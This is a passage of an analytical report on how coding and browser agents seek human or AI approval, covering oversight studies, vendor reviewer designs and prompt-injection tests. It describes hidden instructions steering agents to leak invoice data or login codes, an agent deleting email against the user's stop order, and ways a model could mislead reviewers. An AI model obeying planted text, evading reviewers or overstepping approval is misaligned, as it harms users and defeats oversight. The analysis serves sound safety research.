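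The participants who approved every action individually blocked 59.6% of the overreach and let 94% of the necessary actions through. They were also less likely to approve actions with more serious consequences. Only 21% let the assistant post publicly that the user was travelling, while 88% let it phone the airport to confirm the flight, which nobody had requested but few people would mind. Excluding that phone call, they blocked 68% of the overreach.

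People can use permission prompts to tell good requests from bad ones, and supervision can also help with browser agents. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants supervising an agent were less likely to fall for manipulative web page designs in 14 of 16 tasks, although they focused on the agent's path and noticed less of the rest of the page.

Several differences might explain why Yan's participants refused so much more often than Anthropic's testers. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language. More than a third of the requests were bad, so attentive participants would soon expect more, whereas Anthropic's testers met one bad request in a whole session. Yan's participants also had nothing else to do. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that an agent's user normally has to do their own work while checking the agent's accuracy, judging whether each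 step is safe and foreseeing what it might lead to. A laboratory study that asks people only to judge requests removes most of the conflict between these tasks, so it probably makes human oversight look better than it is.

### What the prompt leaves out

An ordinary approval prompt may not give the user enough information to make a good decision. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send only the summary totals to the auditor. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is unremarkable, so even a careful reader of the prompt would have no reason to refuse.

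They gave 80 volunteers twelve requests each, half of them unsafe, and divided the volunteers among four kinds of prompt:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Plus its exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Plus the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
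| The same facts, with the combined consequence in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

For the invoice case, the last version showed the reviewer that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that sending it would transfer those rows to the auditor. It included no verdict on whether this broke the rules.

Better prompts more than halved the unsafe approvals. Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts, and the gain from also stating the consequence could be due to chance. Hossain and colleagues didn't register their analysis in advance, and volunteers who know their job is to vet requests will read more than a busy programmer would.

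The improvement also took more time. Someone who answers a hundred prompts a day would spend about 27 minutes on the short ones and 55 minutes on the last kind. If developers already resent the quicker version, a vendor seems unlikely to win customers with the slower one. The competitiveness objection therefore applies to prompt design, because a prompt that helps people catch dangerous actions may take longer to answer than one they click through.

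### Confidence without checking

People also misjudge how well they are checking. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people Python tasks to do with a coding agent while smart glasses tracked their gaze. In some tasks the agent's code had a silent defect, meaning one that passed the automatic checks. The instructions warned participants that those checks covered only basic functionality. Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, and in 79% of the cases where they missed one, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

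A visible failure made participants more alert, but only briefly. They caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a task in which the agent's code had visibly failed, but 1 of 11 when there was one trouble-free task in between. The numbers are small, and participants were checking finished code rather than approving commands. But if alertness fades after a single uneventful task, it is unlikely to last through fifty harmless prompts.

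Feedback may help more. Halfway through the study, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their first three solutions had turned out, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% in the first half to 51% in the second. Practice may explain part of the increase. Permission prompts normally don't give this feedback, since a user who approves a risky command and sees no harm learns only that approving it was fine.

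Making an agent's work easier to follow doesn't necessarily help people catch more of its errors. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) redesigned the display of a computer-use agent's actions. The twelve participants found errors faster with the new display, but their overall accuracy barely changed, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. In these studies, people who accepted a wrong answer often justified it by saying that the agent's process looked reasonable.

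### Fewer prompts, or larger ones

If reviewers' attention is limited, asking them to approve fewer actions might help them catch more of the dangerous ones. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires, and finds that the safest policy is to request approval for fewer actions than possible. Suppose five of 100 actions are dangerous. One system requests approval for only the ten riskiest, which include four of the dangerous ones, while another requests approval for all 100. At the refusal rates from Anthropic's study, 17% for fresh reviewers and 5% for tired ones, reviewers would catch an average of 0.7 dangerous actions with the first system and 0.25 with the second. Asking less often nearly triples the number caught, but on average more than four of the five dangerous actions still get through.

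Part of Yan's experiment came close to a real test of selective prompting. For a second group, an AI model reviewed the 18 actions beforehand, let eight run and referred the other ten to the participant, including all seven cases of overreach. These participants saw three harmless prompts instead of eleven, yet they approved 46% of the overreach, against 40% in the group that saw everything. Automatically blocking the ten referred actions would have stopped all the overreach, but also three of the eleven actions the user needed.

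A third group wrote their own rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for categories such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the overreach they were asked about. They blocked less overreach than either of the other groups. All three groups reported feeling firmly in control.

These results raise doubts about Schulman's leash. Yan's selective prompts came at the right time, but people often approved the action anyway. But Schulman wanted more than a click, and this experiment didn't require anyone to show that they understood an action before approving it.

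Another option is for agents to ask for approval of plans instead of single actions, since Claude Code's users push back on plans far more often. But for *Waypoint*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten software practitioners and found that six skimmed plans, limited the time they spent on them or let them through. Five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand, often because they could undo the work or expected to check the result. One described learning to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes". Another skipped a section of a plan and estimated that reading it would have saved half an hour during deployment.

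Felder and colleagues then built a tool that splits a plan into parts, shows the agent's assumptions and lets the developer comment on each part. Sixteen developers compared it with the plan modes in Claude Code and Codex. With the new tool, more of their comments addressed what the software should do and how to verify it. They also felt more in control, but reviewing took longer. Given Yan's results, feeling more in control is not proof of better protection, but the change in what developers commented on is more promising.

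### Already empty, or badly designed

One reading of this evidence is that approving each action provided little real oversight even before anyone dropped it. The security newsletter Resilient Cyber called it "a formality that users power through to maintain their workflow" and advised companies to build hard limits into their systems instead. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says more mildly that the industry's own evidence suggests per-action oversight is "already showing strain". Much of that evidence comes from companies with a commercial interest in agents that ask for approval less often.

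The other explanation is that people gave up on the prompts because vendors designed them badly. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) supports this with reports of agents damaging files. Problems with user review were a factor in 105 of 290 reports. In 80, the user had let actions run without prompts, and in 31, the prompt was too uninformative to support a decision (some reports involved both). A prompt for `python3 setup.py`, for example, looks routine but authorizes whatever code the script contains. The paper concludes that excessive, uninformative prompts drive people to always allow actions.

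On both readings, the prompts people actually had caught few dangerous actions, at least for the average user, so removing them probably did little to reduce most users' safety. The readings differ on whether human approval could have worked better. If it was bound to become an empty ritual, a classifier is a better check. If the design was at fault, vendors abandoned human approval without trying a good version, and the results from Yan and from Hossain and colleagues suggest that a good version would have caught far more.

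However, the experiments that support better prompts were too short to show whether the benefit lasts. Hossain's volunteers judged twelve requests and Yan's participants at most eighteen, while the worst results in Anthropic's study came after fifty. A fair test would give developers the improved prompts for weeks of their own work, with a dangerous request perhaps once in several hundred. It could also include Claude Code's rule that users must name a blocked action to allow it. Typing "force-push this branch" is harder to do by reflex than pressing Enter, but none of these experiments measured whether it makes people think.

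## Approval settings in rival coding agents

Anthropic launched auto mode in March 2026, and within about seven months three competing coding agents also had an AI reviewer that could approve actions in the user's place. OpenAI added one to its agent Codex, Cursor to the agent in its code editor, and GitHub to Copilot, which many programmers use inside Microsoft's editor VS Code. Only Cursor made the reviewer its default, and Google, another large competitor, seems to have moved towards more human approval, so these changes only partly fit the race that the competitiveness objection predicts.

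### How the controls differ

Suppose an agent fixing a website tries to download a software package. If a permission prompt is the only control, the command runs with whatever access the agent has once the user clicks "Allow", so the user's judgement is the only protection.

A sandbox is an isolated space in which the operating system limits what a command can do. Under the default settings described in OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex can edit files and run commands in the project folder without asking, but it has no network access, so a download fails unless Codex gets permission to leave the sandbox. The sandbox can stop a command without anyone having to understand it, but it also stops harmless downloads, and Codex can still ruin files inside the project. The folder with the project's version history is read-only, so the user should be able to recover anything already saved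 there.

An allowlist is a set of allow-rules, like those many Claude Code users have written. If a user allows every command beginning with `npm install`, the agent can install any package it picks without asking. VS Code checks each part of a compound command against the list, but Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* warns that disguised commands can evade this check and recommends a sandbox or container for high-risk work.

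An AI reviewer judges each approval request in context. Codex's version, Auto-review, keeps the sandbox but uses a second agent instead of a person to approve actions outside it, as OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains. If Codex asks to download a package, the reviewer considers what the user wanted, the security policy and the damage the download might do. It refuses critical-risk actions and allows high-risk ones only if the user has authorized them clearly enough. If the reviewer fails or runs out of time, the action doesn't run.

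Cursor tries the allowlist and the sandbox first and sends the remaining actions to a classifier. According to Cursor's *Run Modes*, the classifier can read files on the user's machine, for example to see what a script does before the agent runs it. A person answering an approval prompt would have to open the script themselves.

Copilot's reviewer, called assisted permissions, has less authority than the reviewers in Codex and Claude Code. It approves requests it classifies as clearly safe and sends all others to the user (GitHub, 2026). In the other two tools, a refusal normally goes back to the agent, which looks for another way to do the job. Copilot therefore keeps a person involved in doubtful cases but interrupts the user more often.

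Full access removes the approval prompts and, in Codex, the sandbox as well. But a Codex user can also turn off the prompts and keep the sandbox, in which case the download fails. Two agents that run without approval prompts can therefore pose very different risks.

### The defaults and what changed

The four rivals now start from different places, though all of them offer a mode with no approvals at all:

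| Agent | Earlier default | Default in 2026 | Least supervised mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Codex** | Asks the user before leaving the sandbox (April 2026) | The same | Full Access |
| **Cursor** | Recommends running commands in a sandbox (version 2.0, October 2025) | Auto-review, since May 29 | Run Everything |
| **Copilot in VS Code** | Asks before using tools (June 2025) | Asks, except for common read-only commands | Allow all, or Autopilot |
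| **Google Antigravity** | Some default settings run commands automatically (launch, November 2025) | Setup guide recommends asking | Agent-driven development |

Most of the changes along the way added an option and left the default alone:

| Date | Agent | Change | Changed the default? | Vendor's stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By June 2025 | Copilot | Experimental setting approves every tool call | No | Saves users from clicking "Continue" |
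| March 2026 | Copilot | `/yolo` command, then Autopilot in preview | No | Longer and more complex tasks |
| Late April 2026 | Codex | Auto-review | No | Prompts frustrate users, who then remove all checks; lost productivity |
| May 22, 2026 | Cursor | New users can no longer choose Ask Every Time | No | None |
| May 29, 2026 | Cursor | Auto-review | Yes | Longer runs with fewer interruptions |
| June 2026 | Copilot | Administrators can forbid skipping prompts | No | Governance |
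| October 1, 2026 | Cursor | Option to ask before reading files outside the project | No | None |
| October 26, 2026 | Copilot | Assisted permissions | No | Lets clearly safe requests proceed |

Cursor's change of default was smaller than it looks. In the forum thread *'Composer 2 Fast' prompting to approve most, if not all*, Cursor's staff were already recommending a mode that ran commands automatically in a sandbox. Under Auto-review, a classifier took over many decisions about commands the sandbox couldn't handle. Cursor also withdrew Ask Every Time from new users. They can get the same behaviour by choosing Allowlist and leaving the list empty, but it's unclear how many would think of doing that.

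The way Cursor moved existing users to Auto-review is more troubling. In *Run mode not respected*, a user complained that Cursor's approval prompt included a pre-ticked box marked "Enable Auto-review". Anyone who clicked "Run" without unticking it changed their general setting, even if they had chosen the stricter allowlist. Cursor's representative conceded that the prompt didn't make consent clear enough, and explained that risky commands still had to pass the other checks. A person could give up future approvals while approving a single command, quite possibly by clicking "Run" automatically, the same habit that makes approval prompts weak.

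*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) introduced an automatic reviewer as "a safer default" for coding agents. But according to OpenAI's documentation from the following month, Codex still sends approval requests to the user unless someone changes the setting.

Microsoft's current documentation lists manual permissions as the default for Copilot in VS Code. Users can instead select Autopilot, which approves every action, retries after errors and answers the agent's own questions so that work continues without interruption. VS Code shows a warning the first time someone selects it. In June 2026, Techzine's *VS Code 1.124 Autopilot enabled by default* reported that the new version turned on Autopilot for all users. If Autopilot had become the starting mode, this would have been the most drastic loosening by any vendor. But Neowin's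 *Microsoft releases Visual Studio Code 1.124 with smarter autonomous AI agents* describes it as a permission level within the chat, so Microsoft most likely made it available to everyone as an option.

These defaults apply mainly to someone working with an agent on their own computer. Cursor's cloud agents, which run on dedicated remote machines, never ask for approval. Copilot sessions that work in a separate copy of the project (a "worktree") always use Allow all. A developer can keep the strictest default in the editor and still lose per-action approval by sending the task to the background. Judging the trend from the defaults alone is therefore risky, because vendors can leave them unchanged while more work moves to agents that don't ask for approval.

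### Google's different path

Google's coding environment, Antigravity, began with less supervision than most of its rivals. TechRadar's *Google's AI-powered Antigravity IDE already has some worrying security issues* reported that the security firm PromptArmor had found Antigravity's agent running commands automatically under certain default settings. This made it vulnerable to prompt injection, in which hostile instructions hidden in a web page or file take control of the agent.

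According to rkalani1's summary in *Google Antigravity*, Google's setup guide recommends "review-driven development", where the agent asks before running terminal commands. Users can still choose agent-driven development, where it never asks. The recommendation suggests that Google became more cautious after launch, although it doesn't prove which setting most users have.

Some users evidently don't want the caution. In July 2026, a user called x43 complained in *Antigravity Turbo Mode Broken* that Google's agent still asked for permission every few seconds with every automatic setting switched on, and requested "some sort of auto-classifier mode". Claude Code, Codex and Cursor all had one by then. If vendors simply copied each other's looser settings, Google would probably have added one too, since three rivals offered it and customers were asking for it. Google's agent for the Android Studio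 editor also asks the user first, and runs only common commands such as `ls` without asking. Google's *Manage agent permissions* presents this as a balance between security and productivity.

### What the vendors said about their reasons

When vendors explained looser settings, they talked about their users, and none pointed to a rival. In June 2025 someone complained to Thomas Dohmke, then GitHub's chief executive, about "clicking 'Continue' like it's my full-time job". Dohmke replied by recommending the setting that approves everything, according to Visual Studio Magazine's *Quick Tip for Faster Vibe Coding with Agentic AI in VS Code* (2025). Cursor opened its launch post for Auto-review by saying that agents could now run longer with fewer interruptions.

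OpenAI gave the fullest explanation, in which Trębacz and colleagues argue that frequent approval prompts make people less safe because frustrated users switch to Full Access, write rules that allow far too much, or approve commands they don't understand. A sizable minority of OpenAI's staff had allowed every command beginning with "python". One configuration file always allowed Codex to launch another copy of itself with all checks off.

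They also mention speed, writing that "a personal team of expert agents cannot halt production every few minutes". In their illustration of Codex at work inside OpenAI, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stay in the sandbox. Under manual approval, each of the other 720 would interrupt someone. Auto-review approves 713 of them and refuses seven. Codex finds a safer way to continue in four of those seven cases, which leaves three for a person to handle. This cuts interruptions by a factor of 240, close to the roughly 200 that OpenAI reports.

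This supports the claim that approval is burdensome, and it comes from engineers who wanted to remove that burden from their own work. It's weaker evidence that competition played a part. A company would be unlikely to announce that it had weakened a safety check because a rival did, so silence about rivals is weak evidence either way. Competition also reaches vendors through their users. A customer who gets used to fewer prompts in one product can demand the same from another, and the second vendor will see this as user demand.

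In OpenAI's account, Trębacz and colleagues explain that an agent trained to finish its task has a reason to treat an approval boundary as another obstacle, so they gave approval decisions to a separate reviewer. They hope agents will eventually deserve the same permissions as employees, but say that today's don't. Their account is evidence against the idea that vendors dropped approval prompts because they had come to trust their agents.

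### Who followed whom

Anthropic released its reviewer in March, OpenAI released one about a month later, and Cursor released its own five weeks after that, under the same name as OpenAI's. The shared name suggests that Cursor was at least paying attention to OpenAI's product.

OpenAI may have developed its reviewer independently. *Codex CLI Guardian Approval* (Vaughan, 2026) explained how to configure it under an earlier name on April 20, before the official launch. OpenAI could have built it in the four weeks after Anthropic's announcement, but it seems more likely that the two companies were working on the same idea at the same time. Anthropic's launch might still have affected when OpenAI released its version.

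The order of GitHub's releases doesn't fit a race to remove checks. Visual Studio Magazine's *Hands On with VS Code 1.111 Autopilot Preview* (2026) dates Autopilot to March 9, about two weeks before Anthropic introduced auto mode. GitHub had also just added the `/yolo` command, which it advised people to use with a sandbox. So GitHub first offered approval without any reviewer, and the more careful alternative became generally available only in October. In between, GitHub let administrators forbid employees from skipping the prompts (*Enterprise-managed settings now support bypass permission controls*, 2026).

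The products changed their defaults in a different order again. Cursor made its reviewer the default on May 29, eleven weeks before Claude Code made auto mode the default for most of its paying customers. Anthropic might have been responding to Cursor, but when it announced the change, it compared auto mode with Codex, whose default hadn't changed, and didn't mention Cursor.

Better models are another plausible cause. Auto-review launched with GPT-5.4 Thinking as the reviewer, and OpenAI found that more powerful models were better at spotting risks and working out what the user wanted. If reviewers became good enough at several companies in the same season, similar products would have appeared together without anyone copying. The timing of model releases can't show whether better models were the cause, because there were so many releases that almost any change to approval settings in 2026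 came shortly after one. GitHub, for example, added GPT-6.1 Terra to Copilot on the day it released assisted permissions.

All these vendors also sell to the same impatient programmers, so release dates can't show whether each vendor was responding to competitors, to customer pressure it would have felt without rivals, or to a shared technical advance. Figures on lost customers or internal documents about the decisions would help. A vendor with no serious competitors would make a useful comparison, but the market for coding agents doesn't have one. The design is still spreading. Snowflake, a data company, now offers a preview mode in its coding agent that runs routine actions and asks for approval only when one looks risky.

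Codex, Cursor, Copilot and Antigravity all offer full access, which has no approval prompts and no reviewer to wait for, but none has made it the default for ordinary work on a user's own machine. If speed were all that mattered, full access should have become the default. The vendors' decision to stop short of that is more informative than the order in which they changed their settings. OpenAI describes Auto-review as somewhat slower but more secure than full access. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* shows that, for its own internal use, the company requires Codex to stay inside a sandbox and restricts which sites it can contact.

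### Competing on safety

Vendors now also advertise how well their automatic approval resists attack. For its August announcement, Anthropic commissioned the testing company Trajectory Labs to compare Claude Code with Codex, using the versions available on July 17, 2026. Trajectory Labs tried 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. In real use, a successful attack would have led to harm such as stolen data or financial fraud.

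| Agent and mode | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, auto mode | 0 of 720 for each model |
| Claude models with permission checks bypassed | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex with Auto-review | 5.83% (42 of 720) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex with Full Access | 19.03% (137 of 720) |

Anthropic paid for the test and published it to promote auto mode, but it did not see the scenarios beforehand. The attackers had tuned their attacks against an older Claude model, Opus 4.7, which if anything should have made the test harder for Claude than for GPT.

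The headline figures are good evidence that Claude models were harder to hijack in this setup, but they provide very little evidence about which company built the better reviewer. The Claude models resisted nearly every attack without a reviewer, so auto mode had almost nothing left to stop. Auto-review cut successful attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol by more than two-thirds.

Another reason for caution is that the ten attempts at each scenario are not independent tests. If they usually end the same way, the effective sample is closer to 72 than 720, and zero successes would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 4%. Trajectory Labs connected both agents to the same browser tools, which left out the protections in each company's own browser extension. Anthropic also noted that OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review the week before the announcement, which could change the results.

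OpenAI had published its own figures in April. On synthetic tests, Auto-review blocked 99.3% of prompt injections that tried to run hostile code, steal secrets or upload data, but 90.2% when the test included destructive deletions and tampering. OpenAI said most of the extra misses were actions that weren't serious enough to block. Auto-review also caught 90.3% of cases where the agent went too far without any attacker. OpenAI warned that its testers had found ways to mislead Auto-review, and that a model hiding its intentions could make a harmful request look innocent or do damage inside the sandbox, where Auto-review doesn't check actions.

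A market that rewards better automated reviewers could protect users even as it removes human approval. That would confirm the critics' forecast that people would stop approving agents' actions, but weaken their forecast about safety. Corporate customers add to the pressure for better reviewers, because someone at the company has to answer for accidents. GitHub lets administrators block Allow All while keeping assisted permissions available. *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported in November that Google is previewing a judge model for its cloud customers that can stop an agent's action if it breaks the company's rules.

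This kind of competition only works if customers can compare the products, and so far they mostly can't. The companies' tests use different attacks and definitions of a dangerous action. Rojas (2026) pointed out in *GitHub Copilot lets AI approve its own terminal commands* that GitHub hasn't published the rules its reviewer uses or how often people later overrule it. Cursor tells users to treat its Auto-review as a convenience, not a security boundary, and advises anyone who needs strict control to go back to approving calls themselves.

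## Agents that operate browsers and computers

When a coding agent damages a project, the developer can often restore the files from the version history. A computer-use agent may buy the wrong ticket or email the wrong person, neither of which can be undone so easily. At first, vendors involved people much more in these products than in coding agents. By December 2026, OpenAI had dropped much of the supervision and made logins easier to delegate, but it still required a person to approve every purchase through its own payment system.

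### Operator's safeguards

On October 22, 2024, Anthropic released a model that could use a computer. The model needed suitable software to do this, according to *Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024-10-22)*, its entry in the AI Agent Index, a catalogue of agents hosted at MIT. Developers had to build that software, so they also decided when the model would stop for human input. Anthropic advised them to have a person confirm actions with real consequences, such as financial transactions.

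OpenAI made more of these decisions itself when it launched Operator, a browser agent for consumers, in January 2025. *ChatGPT Operator system prompt* (Willison, 2025) reproduces instructions that told Operator to ask for confirmation before the final step of any task with outside effects, such as a purchase, a deletion or a message, but not before intermediate steps. If a user asked for groceries, for example, Operator could open the shop's website and fill the cart without asking, but had to ask before placing the order.

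If the shop requires a password or card number, Operator prompts the user to take over the browser. It takes no screenshots while the user types, so the model never receives these details. After the user hands back control, Operator prompts them to approve the order before submitting it.

Operator also had a watch mode, which required the user to supervise the agent on sensitive sites such as email and financial services. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025), Operator would decline some tasks altogether, including bank transactions and decisions about job applications.

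Confirmation resembles Schulman's leash because the agent works freely until it reaches a consequential step. Takeover mostly protects secrets. Watch mode was the most demanding of these safeguards and the only one that might catch a mistake nobody had thought to write a rule for, but it removed much of the reason to have an agent. Futurism compared the experience to supervising a grandparent on Facebook, and quoted a user who found Operator too slow but was annoyed that it didn't ask for help when it clearly needed to.

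### How often the agent asked

OpenAI (2025) reported in May that Operator had asked for confirmation in 92% of the test cases where it should have. The figure rose to 94% when OpenAI replaced the underlying model with a version of o3, which asked before every financial transaction in the test.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (July 2025) gives slightly lower figures of 90.8% and 92.1% for the same two versions, and 91.0% for their successor, ChatGPT agent. OpenAI considered the 91.0% an underestimate because many of the recorded failures weren't real. ChatGPT agent asked before all the financial transactions and permission changes in the test, and before 99.9% of high-stakes messages.

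In February 2025, the *Washington Post* columnist Geoffrey Fowler reported that Operator had spent $31 on a dozen eggs when he had asked it only to find cheap ones. AARP later described the agent as going "rogue".

These rates also measure only whether the agent asks. If it asks about 91% of bad actions and the user refuses 13.6% of those, as testers did in Anthropic's coding study, the two steps together stop about 12% of bad actions. With the 59.6% refusal rate from Yan's study of an everyday assistant, they stop about 54%. The second figure is probably closer to the truth for purchases, because most people can judge a grocery order better than a shell command. Either way, getting the user to look carefully would help much more than making the agent ask every time.

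### What OpenAI changed

ChatGPT agent replaced Operator in July 2025 and kept its main safeguards. Once the agent entered a sensitive context, such as a logged-in bank account, watch mode stayed on for the rest of the task, and the agent paused if the user became inactive or left the conversation. OpenAI said it might revisit this requirement as it improved other protections.

In testing, ChatGPT agent refused 89% of high-stakes financial tasks, such as account transfers, down from 98% for the o3 version of Operator.

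OpenAI has since retired ChatGPT agent and directs users to ChatGPT Work, which has a browser on a remote computer. At first this cloud browser was stricter than Operator. In an earlier version of its guide, OpenAI told users to stick to public sites that required no sign-in or payment. Notebookcheck noted that OpenAI soon reversed the policy on sign-ins.

The current rules combine old and new forms of approval:

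| | Operator, January 2025 | ChatGPT Work and dots, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Opening a new site** | No general approval step described at launch | Asks by default; the user can let an AI check decide |
| **Signing in** | User takes over the browser and types the password | User fills in a secure form or, with dots, approves a saved login |
| **Entering card details** | User takes over the browser | User adds a card once to ChatGPT Wallet, where available |
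| **Buying something** | Asks before submitting the order | Asks; Wallet also requires a security check |
| **Working on sensitive sites** | User must watch email and financial sites | The cloud browser's guide describes no watching requirement |

The biggest change is that users no longer have to watch the agent work. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* says a task can continue after users close their computer or turn off their phone, including on sites where they have signed in. Its examples include updating records in accounting software. The agent pauses if it needs information, a login or a confirmation. OpenAI's Atlas browser was more cautious: according to OpenAI, its agent mode paused on sites such as those of financial institutions to make sure the user was watching.

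OpenAI went further in September 2026 with dots, always-on agents that look for ways to help between conversations. The outline of its *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) includes custom rules, where users set their preferences, and a separate check before a dot acts.

On December 2, OpenAI extended dots from its most expensive consumer plan to the cheaper Plus plan and let them sign in with saved passwords. Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026) explains that the user approves the login once, and the dot stays signed in until the session expires or the user clears it. ChatGPT agent also kept its sessions, but the user typed the password, whereas a dot's user can approve the login without typing it. In the same release, OpenAI announced a view in which people can monitor, stop or redirect background tasks (Ortiz, *Dots opens up*, 2026).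 Users can watch tasks in this view, whereas Operator required them to watch on some sites.

By contrast, ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI introduced in November with American Express, Mastercard and Visa, requires the user to approve each purchase. The user reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves with a check such as Face ID. The payment network issues a token only after this approval. The token is a substitute card number that the agent can use without seeing the real one.

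Wallet's approval step is a firmer control than Operator's confirmation because the agent can't get a token until the user approves. Operator's confirmation depended on the model to ask. But many shops keep a customer's card on file, and an agent signed in to one of them may be able to buy something without Wallet, in which case the user still depends on the agent to ask. Also, a fingerprint proves who approved a purchase but doesn't prove that they read the details.

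### Rival browser agents

When Anthropic introduced its browser extension, Claude for Chrome, in August 2025, Claude asked before high-risk actions such as publishing, buying or sharing personal data. According to Anthropic's current guide, users can approve a single action or always allow actions on a particular site, although Claude must still ask before every action on some websites. In October, Anthropic extended auto mode to most Claude apps, which moved its defaults towards automatic approval outside programming too.

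Google's auto browse feature for Chrome, launched in January 2026, pauses before purchases and social media posts. xAI's agent has looser controls on routine work. Its Auto Review checks each action, and most actions then run without the user's approval, according to xAI's *Use Grok Bot*. When an action does need approval, a card shows the user the proposed operation and its inputs. The review doesn't treat text from an email or web page as a request from the user, which should make instructions on a hostile page less likely to pass.

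In August 2025, researchers at Brave, a rival browser company, showed that hidden text in a Reddit comment could make Perplexity's browser, Comet, fetch a one-time login code from the user's email and post it publicly. The user had only asked for a summary of the page.

The 2025 edition of the AI Agent Index, published in February 2026, compared 30 agents. It placed browser agents at the high end of its autonomy scale and found that users had limited opportunities to intervene partway through a task. Only four of the 13 agents with the most autonomy had published safety evaluations of their behaviour as agents. OpenAI's confirmation rates are therefore unusual in being public, but they are more than a year old. Without newer figures from OpenAI or comparable ones from its rivals, it is impossible to tell which current product most reliably asks for confirmation.

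### An OpenClaw agent that forgot to ask

OpenClaw is an open-source personal agent that runs on the user's computer and takes instructions through chat apps. The user chooses which accounts it can access, and there may be no company between the agent and those accounts to require confirmation of its actions.

In February 2026, Summer Yue, an alignment researcher at Meta, wrote on X that OpenClaw had deleted messages from her email inbox without her approval. She had told the agent to suggest messages to delete or archive and to do nothing until she approved. This had worked well on a small test inbox. On her real inbox, the agent kept deleting messages even after she used her phone to tell it to stop, and she had to run to the computer to stop it.

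Yue thought the size of the real inbox caused the problem. The agent had condensed its conversation history to save space and lost her instruction to wait for approval, which existed only in that history. Claude Code can lose instructions in the same way, but its classifier still checks risky actions.

Afterwards, the agent wrote the rule into its long-term memory file. That should make the rule harder to lose, but the model still has to follow it. Letting the agent read the inbox but not delete anything would have been safer, because that limit wouldn't have depended on the agent's memory.

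Competition had little to do with this failure. Yue wanted the agent to need her approval and believed that it did. Trust played a part, since she moved the agent to her real inbox after it had behaved well on a test inbox. She could see that something was going wrong, but the stop command didn't work. ChatGPT's cloud browser has had a similar but milder problem. The reviewer in MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature* was asked to take over the browser and couldn't, in some cases because the interface had frozen.

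### Booking a trip

Suppose an American ChatGPT Plus subscriber asks a dot to book a flight and a hotel in Chicago. The user has saved logins for the airline and the hotel, has a card in Wallet, and has kept the default rule for opening new sites. If both companies accept Wallet purchases by agents, the dot should stop at these points:

| Step | First trip | Second trip, same companies |
|---|---|---|
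| Open the airline's site | **Stop:** allow the site | Continues |
| Open the hotel's site | **Stop:** allow the site | Continues |
| Compare flights and rooms | Continues | Continues |
| Sign in to the airline | **Stop:** approve the saved login | Continues if still signed in |
| Sign in to the hotel | **Stop:** approve the saved login | Continues if still signed in |
| Pay for the flight | **Stop:** review and pass a security check | **Stop:** the same |
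| Pay for the hotel | **Stop:** review and pass a security check | **Stop:** the same |

The agent stops six times in the first run and twice in the second. It would stop more often if a site required a two-factor code, a session expired, or it had to ask which flight the user prefers.

If each stop takes 30 seconds and the dot's own work takes 20 minutes, oversight takes 3 of the 23 minutes on the first trip, or 13%, and 1 of the 21 minutes on the second, or about 5%. Even 5% is well above Christiano's 1%, but few people would resent spending a minute on two payments that might total several hundred dollars, whereas a programmer may face that many prompts in a few minutes.

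The user is also most likely to notice a mistake at the two remaining stops. A wrong date or an unexpectedly high price is easy to recognise if the screen shows it clearly. The comparison of flights is harder to check. If the agent overlooked a cheaper flight, or a website manipulated it into choosing a worse one, the payment screen may look normal.

### Why purchases still need approval

Human confirmation has declined less for browser and computer agents than for coding agents, but this is mainly true of purchases and other commitments. Logging in takes less effort than it did in 2025, and OpenAI's cloud browser mostly no longer requires users to watch the agent. AI checks now handle some approvals, with ChatGPT users able to let an AI decide whether a new site is safe to open. OpenAI offers a similar option for low-risk actions in connected apps.

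The usual explanation for confirmations, that purchases and messages can't be undone, fits the list of actions that need approval but doesn't explain the difference from coding. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) justified confirmations as a chance for the user to check the work "before it becomes permanent". Deleting a production database can be as permanent as sending an email, and coding agents now let classifiers make such decisions by default. Purchases have the strictest check, even though the buyer can sometimes return the item or dispute the charge, which may make a card purchase easier to reverse than either.

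Hostile web pages better explain why the safeguards existed. When OpenAI tested ChatGPT agent's model without its surrounding defences, the model ignored 95% of irrelevant instructions planted in pages. But it resisted only 67% of attacks that tried to make it fetch and send out sensitive data, compared with 75% for the o3 version of Operator. A person who must approve the final step might stop some of the attacks that the model doesn't resist.

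However, stealing data doesn't require a purchase, and the theft may happen between confirmations. Watch mode offered some protection against that, and it is the safeguard OpenAI has cut back most. OpenAI may have judged that newer models and monitors made watching unnecessary, although it still warns users that its defences don't remove the risk. It would be odd to cut back watch mode and keep the payment screen if hostile pages were the main reason to keep people involved.

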